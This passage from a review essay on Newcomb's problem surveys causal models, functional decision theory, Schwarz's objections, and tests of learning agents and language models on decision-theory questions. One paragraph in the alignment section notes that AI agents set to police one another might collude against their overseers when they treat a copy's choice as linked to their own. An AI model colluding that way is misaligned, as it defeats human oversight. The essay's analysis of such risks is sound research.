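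They accept that a similar regress affects the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two people does better by betraying the other. Many readers will take this as a sign that the argument proves too much. The predictor could also stop the regress simply by forecasting how many boxes this player will have taken by noon tomorrow. That forecast identifies an event by its time and place, so no one needs to describe the player's beliefs to understand it.

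Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, rejects both diagnoses. According to Slezak, Levi thinks the choice is under-specified. Slezak replies that the problem is clear but paradoxical, like the sentence "This sentence is false". In his reconstruction, the player chooses the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts, and the predictor forecasts whatever the player chooses, so the player chooses the opposite of what the player chooses. He describes the problem as a game against oneself, in which the predictor acts as a mirror.

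The contradiction is real, but it arises only if the player tries to do the opposite of the forecast. Ordinary two-boxers take both boxes whatever the forecast was, so if it was two-boxing, they have done what the predictor expected.

Slezak also objects to the common-cause reading. He argues that the brain state that matters is the one at the moment of decision, and that a forecast made earlier must have used a different one. He thinks the link between choice and box is meant to be science fiction, and that looking for a plausible cause misses the point. But he proposes a laboratory version in which electrodes detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a conscious decision and a computer fills the box accordingly. That brain activity would cause both the decision and the contents of the box, which is the common-cause structure he rejects.

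Burgess's *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* sets out to restore the problem's legitimacy against Maitzen and Wilson, Slezak and the philosopher Graham Priest. Burgess treats it as a common-cause problem with two stages. In the first, before the predictor has gathered its evidence, players should commit themselves to taking one box. In the second, they should take both, but by then it is already decided whether they will get most of the money.

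### What the predictor knows

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, finds a different gap in the problem's description. The player, Alice, is uncertain what she will do, and the predictor, Omega, has all her data and perhaps more. Omega calculates the probability that she will one-box and puts the million in box B with that probability. Hoang always conditions on Alice's choice rather than intervening on it.

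If Omega has no extra data, Alice already knows what probability it will calculate. She learns nothing new about the opaque box from her choice, so she should take both boxes. If Omega's extra data make it nearly omniscient, her choice is strong evidence about what the opaque box contains, and she should take only that box.

Omega needs very little accuracy for one-boxing to become the better choice. Suppose Alice thinks she is 50% likely to one-box. If she expects Omega's estimate of that probability to be either 49% or 51%, each equally likely, then one-boxing raises her probability of finding the million by only 0.0004 compared with two-boxing. That is worth $400, which is less than the $1,000 in box A. If she expects 48% or 52%, the difference is 0.0016, worth $1,600, and she should take one box.

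According to these results, Realist and Fearful describe opposite extremes of how much Omega knows. Choice and forecast are independent, as Realist assumes, when Omega knows nothing extra, and almost perfectly correlated, as Fearful assumes, when Omega knows nearly everything. This supports Wolpert and Benford's view that the story can be filled in to favour either answer. But a highly accurate predictor must be close to Fearful's extreme, so the standard story already has an answer for someone who decides using only conditional probabilities.

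Hoang's predictor, Omega, fills the box by the same rule as Scott Aaronson's, but their players can have different best choices. Aaronson's player sets the probability of one-boxing and should one-box for certain. Hoang's player, Alice, already has such a probability and learns from her act, so she should two-box if Omega has no extra data. Wolpert and Benford are right to ask here what the player controls.

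### Sjölander's causal model

The most detailed recent formalisation is Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026). It doesn't cite Wolpert and Benford, but it tests whether a full specification of the problem leads to a single answer. Sjölander uses structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its causes and some random variation. A player's background traits and decision theory can affect both the act and the forecast, but the act and the forecast don't affect each other.

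In this model, CDT recommends taking two boxes, while EDT recommends taking one if the predictor's accuracy is above the threshold that Lewis worked out. The two theories then give different answers for the same model, as in the 99% example.

Sjölander then asks which theory is better, and complains that philosophers often rank theories without saying what they are measuring. He measures a theory by the average payoff people would get if a policy-maker could make everyone follow it, for example through education. The result depends on how much more likely a two-boxing forecast becomes when everyone switches from EDT to CDT. CDT does better if the increase is less than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, which is 0.001 here, and EDT does better if it is more.

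A predictor who uses only age, sex and education won't notice a switch from teaching EDT to teaching CDT. Box B is then just as likely to hold the million under either theory, and people who follow CDT earn $1,000 more on average. A predictor who detects the theory itself, perhaps from brain activity or body language, will notice the switch. If this predictor is right 99% of the time under both theories, the chance of a two-boxing forecast rises from 1% to 99%, and people who follow EDT earn $979,000 more on average. Both predictors could have the same record of success before the switch, so a policy-maker can't tell from past accuracy which theory to teach.

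The player can also randomise in this model without contradiction. Sjölander lets the chance of a two-boxing forecast depend on the player's probability of two-boxing, and finds that a mixture can sometimes be best. If the chance of that forecast is the square of the player's probability, the best policy is to two-box with probability 1 in 2,000, which earns an average of 25 cents more per game than always one-boxing.

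Sjölander's recommendation about which theory to promote doesn't settle what a player should do once the boxes are full. A defender of CDT can agree that EDT is the better theory to teach when the predictor can detect it, and still say that each player would gain $1,000 by taking the second box. The model identifies a fact missing from Newcomb's story, namely whether the forecast would change if people started reasoning differently. That fact is causal, as Li and Zenker said the missing information would be, but EDT and CDT still recommend different choices once it is supplied.

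## The argument in AI alignment research

Nobody can predict human choices almost perfectly, but a copy of an AI system may be enough to predict what it will do. Anyone with the system's source code or model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can inspect it, or run it on a question in advance and see what it does. For this reason, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, expect AI systems to face Newcomb-like situations often.

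They give two reasons for alignment researchers to care. First, people who delegate decisions to machines need to know what good decision-making is. Second, some safety proposals have AI agents police one another, in the hope that each agent will gain more by betraying the others than by colluding, but agents that treat a copy's decision as tied to their own might collude against their overseers anyway.

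### The missing computation

In March 2010, readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, discussed Wolpert and Benford's first preprint. One commenter read the section with the two factorisations and didn't find it very insightful. In the commenter's summary, Fearful's choice influences the forecast, while the forecast influences Realist's choice. The commenter objected that both graphs leave out a "timeless" node that influences both the choice and the forecast, and thought that including it would represent the story more faithfully.

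The summary is wrong about Realist, whose choice has the same probabilities after either forecast, but the objection doesn't depend on that error. The commenter credited the extra node to Anna Salamon and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Salamon had written in 2009 that causal graphs help explain what an agent "could" do, but that "could" can still be defined in at least three ways. Yudkowsky had listed the constraints that a causal graph of Newcomb's problem must meet. The forecast is in the past and doesn't directly influence the player, but it correlates with the choice. The two remain correlated even if players inspect their own source code, as long as they haven't yet worked out what choice it will produce.

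Yudkowsky's solution was to add a node for the result of the player's computation. Two calculators given the same sum show the same answer, though neither affects the other, and a player and a good predictor could be related in the same way. In his timeless decision theory, the agent chooses as if setting the result of its computation wherever that result appears. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed the idea into functional decision theory (FDT), which recommends the output that is best for one's decision procedure to give wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure.

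Adding the node doesn't refute Wolpert and Benford's algebra, because choice and forecast still have a joint distribution that factors both ways. If the player sets the result of the computation and the act always follows it, the payoffs are those of Fearful's game. The node adds an explanation of how the player could have Fearful's kind of control over a forecast that already exists. FDT and CDT disagree about whether the player has that control.

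### Submitting code or choosing an act

In a later LessWrong thread, one commenter came close to Wolpert and Benford's diagnosis, calling Newcomb's problem underspecified and offering two ways to complete it. In one, the player chooses what code to submit to the predictor, an engineer who can test-run it as often as he likes, so the player should submit code that one-boxes. In the other, a bug makes the predictor forecast someone else's choice, so the player should take both boxes. According to the commenter, one-boxers and two-boxers have different versions in mind.

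Another commenter thought the problem might be inconsistent, because nobody could reliably predict a player who flips a fair coin. This commenter knew of Wolpert and Benford's papers but couldn't tell how well they had stood up to outside analysis. Someone suggested adding a rule for players who randomise, much like Nozick's or Aaronson's. Such a rule removes the inconsistency, but people still disagree about whether to take one box or both. Others pointed out that defenders of CDT don't need the problem to be inconsistent, because they can accept the predictor's record and still take both boxes.

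The statistician Radford Neal makes a similar point against Wolpert and Benford by name. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), he writes that making the choice and the forecast probabilistically independent "discards the defining feature of Newcomb's problem", which is the predictor's skill.

Neal thinks that CDT is right in every version of the problem but that its advice depends on how the predictor works. A predictor who exploits statistical patterns could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, and the player should then take both boxes. Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the player's thoughts. If the simulated mind is conscious in the same way as the original, the player can't tell whether they are the original or the simulation.

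Suppose a player thinks they are equally likely to be the simulation or the real player, and cares only about what the real player wins. One-boxing puts $1,000,000 in box B if the player is the simulation and gives up $1,000 if the player is real. The expected gain from one-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 minus 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500, so CDT recommends one box. If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, Neal finds that the player may do best to randomise.

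Neal acknowledges that some readers will think the simulation breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem. The simulation also relies on a disputed view of consciousness and on technology that doesn't exist for humans. The technology is much less of an obstacle for software, which others can already run in advance. Neal's results support Wolpert and Benford's view that the story needs more detail, but not their view that the detail ends the conflict between principles. EDT and CDT still recommend different choices when the predictor is Neal's statistical one, even though he describes its method in full.

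### One graph, three operations

MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories using the same graph. They start with the choice, the forecast and the payoff. Arrows run from the choice and the forecast to the payoff, and a third arrow, from the choice to the forecast, represents their correlation, not a causal effect.

To make every arrow causal, they replace it with a common cause, the player's predisposition. They then make the predisposition more precise by giving each variable a "mechanism", another variable that sets how the first responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of the choice is the player's decision rule. The predictor's method depends on this rule, so the graph has two paths from the rule to the payoff:

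- decision rule → choice → payoff
- decision rule → predictor's method → forecast → payoff

EDT conditions on the choice. The choice is evidence about the rule, and therefore about the forecast, so both paths count. CDT intervenes on the choice, which cuts the arrow from the rule, so the choice no longer carries any information about the forecast. FDT intervenes on the rule, which changes the choice and the forecast together. With the 99% predictor from the earlier example, and half of all players disposed to one-box, the expected payoffs are:

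| Theory | Operation | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | Condition on the choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| **CDT** | Intervene on the choice | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| **FDT** | Intervene on the rule | $990,000 | $11,000 |

All three rows come from one graph with one set of probabilities, so the theories disagree about which operation to perform on it. MacDermott and colleagues also describe how someone could measure the quantities each theory uses. For EDT, an observer would record what players choose and win. For CDT, an outsider would have to assign acts at random, in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. To measure the effect of intervening on the decision rule, the outsider would assign whole rules at random. These methods would produce different averages from the same population without any contradiction.

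Causal decision theories also differ on how many boxes to take. A version of CDT that intervenes on the rule instead of the act takes one box. Of the six theories that MacDermott and colleagues classify, only ordinary CDT takes two.

The causal model Sjölander uses also has a variable for the agent's beliefs about the situation. Two players could then disagree simply because they have different beliefs about the predictor, which is closer to what Wolpert and Benford describe.

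One graph isn't enough for the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent must decide whether to cooperate with an opponent that has identical source code. Intervening on the agent's rule could mean altering only its own compiled program, which leaves the twin's rule unchanged, or altering what the source code does everywhere, which changes the twin's rule too. MacDermott and colleagues draw separate graphs for these physical and "logical" kinds of causation, and FDT requires the logical one. In this case the disagreement between CDT and FDT is partly about the graph, as Wolpert and Benford would expect.

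### Transparent boxes

Wolpert and Benford's warning about inconsistent descriptions applies most clearly when both boxes are transparent. The player then sees whether box B holds the million before choosing, and can base the choice on what is there. MacDermott and colleagues consider a player who takes only B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. The predictor will always be wrong about this player's decision.

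They avoid the problem by having the predictor forecast something else, namely what the player would do on seeing the million. The two versions treat the player's four possible rules differently, even if the predictor is perfect:

| Player's rule | Predictor forecasts the decision | Predictor forecasts the response to a full box |
|---|---|---|
| **Always take B only** | B is full: $1,000,000 | B is full: $1,000,000 |
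| **Always take both** | B is empty: $1,000 | B is empty: $1,000 |
| **B only if full, both if empty** | B could be full or empty | B is full: $1,000,000 |
| **Both if full, B only if empty** | Impossible | B is empty: $0 |

In Wolpert and Benford's terms, the version in the middle column is over-played, because the last rule fits no joint distribution. It is also under-played, because the third rule makes either forecast correct. In this version a player can conflict with the predictor's accuracy without randomising, whereas with closed boxes only mixed strategies did so.

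The best rule can also depend on the version. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about the response to a full box, the third rule earns $990,010 on average, $10 more than always taking only B. If the predictor instead forecasts the decision and must be right exactly 99% of the time, the third rule is impossible because it would make every forecast correct, and the best remaining rule is to always take only B.

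MacDermott and colleagues suggest the general principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, not on the decision itself. Any link from rule to forecast is then compatible with any response to the forecast, and the graph has no cycle. They also mention forbidding the troublesome rules, but that limits the player's freedom. They note that the problem isn't fundamentally causal, since the behavior of the player in the last row would contradict even a bare statement of how often the predictor is right.

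The theories still disagree once the problem is well defined. A player who sees the million learns nothing more about it by choosing, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. (One sentence in the paper gives one-boxing as CDT's answer here, but the summary table correctly gives two-boxing.) FDT recommends taking one box, because it evaluates the player's whole decision rule without first conditioning on what the player has seen, a feature known as updatelessness. Players who would take both boxes on seeing the million earn only $11,000 on average, because they rarely see it.

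### Objections to FDT

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He describes someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, this person should not pay, because a blackmailer who can predict people would probably have left a non-payer alone. Schwarz finds this advice "insane", since the person has already been blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

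Schwarz also questions the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people already facing blackmail, or already looking at a full box B, those who follow CDT do better. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes how rarely they face blackmail and how often they find the box full. Even then, the result depends on the environment, since someone could set out to punish FDT agents. Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others and has a vengeful streak, which would also deter blackmailers.

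MacDermott and colleagues don't answer Schwarz by name, but they defend the wider comparison. Before seeing the boxes, EDT and CDT agents would both pay for a way to commit themselves to one-boxing if they see the million, and an updateless agent gets the same benefit without needing to commit itself. This is a good reason to build an updateless agent, but it is less persuasive as advice to someone who can already see the million, the case Schwarz has in mind.

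Schwarz's technical objection is harder to answer. An FDT agent has to work out what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output that it doesn't in fact give. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such a false assumption, including that box B is both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main open question for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues agree that nobody can yet say how an FDT agent would learn the effects of a logical intervention, even in principle. They suggest that an updateless form of EDT, which only conditions on the rule, would probably do as well. A problem can therefore be incomplete for FDT even when every ordinary probability and cause is known.

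### Tests on learning agents and language models

Recent experiments mostly treat Newcomb-like problems as well defined. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a learning agent that judges each policy by its worst expected result across a set of hypotheses. They tested it on a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing, and a predictor of accuracy α reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability

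q = (2α − 1)p + (1 − α)

At α = 1, this is Scott Aaronson's predictor, who forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the player one-boxes. At lower accuracy, the predictor in effect sometimes ignores the policy and flips a coin. The expected payoff is 10q + (1 − p), which rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls when α is below 0.55. As in Aaronson's game, mixed strategies cause no contradiction.

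Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy on both sides of the threshold. But it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an EDT agent would also one-box against an accurate predictor, but they think it would do so for the wrong reason. Neither they nor MacDermott and colleagues cite Wolpert and Benford.

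Researchers also test how language models reason about these problems. The main question set is DTBench, which the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, which publishes benchmark results, DTBench has 407 capability questions, which have objectively correct answers, and 130 attitude questions, which don't. An attitude question might ask whether the model would take one box. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. Their paper doesn't mention Wolpert and Benford either.

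A score of 98% means that the model can work out what follows from a description, including what each theory recommends. It doesn't show which theory is right. On the attitude questions, the 2024 study found that more capable models were more likely to one-box, according to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026). *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) quotes a similar finding from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which greater capability went with attitudes "more favorable to EDT". These models may equally be leaning towards FDT, since only a few of DTBench's questions separate the two, according to its makers' comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

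Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was, and sampled each decision ten times. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of samples, and never cooperated at 100%.

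In their written reasoning, some models condition on their own choice by treating the score as the probability that the other player will make the same choice. Others, such as GPT-5.4 mini, tend to treat the other player's decision as fixed. The score is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify what a player who acts differently will do. The models usually assumed such a player would defect, but a few assumed it would do the opposite of whatever they chose.

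Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. At a score of 60%, cooperating is worth 1.8 under either assumption. Defecting is worth 1 if a player who doesn't match always defects, but 2.6 if that player does the opposite of what the model does. A model that conditions on its choice should therefore cooperate in the first case and defect in the second. Here the description omits a probability that decides the answer, as Wolpert and Benford say Newcomb's problem does.
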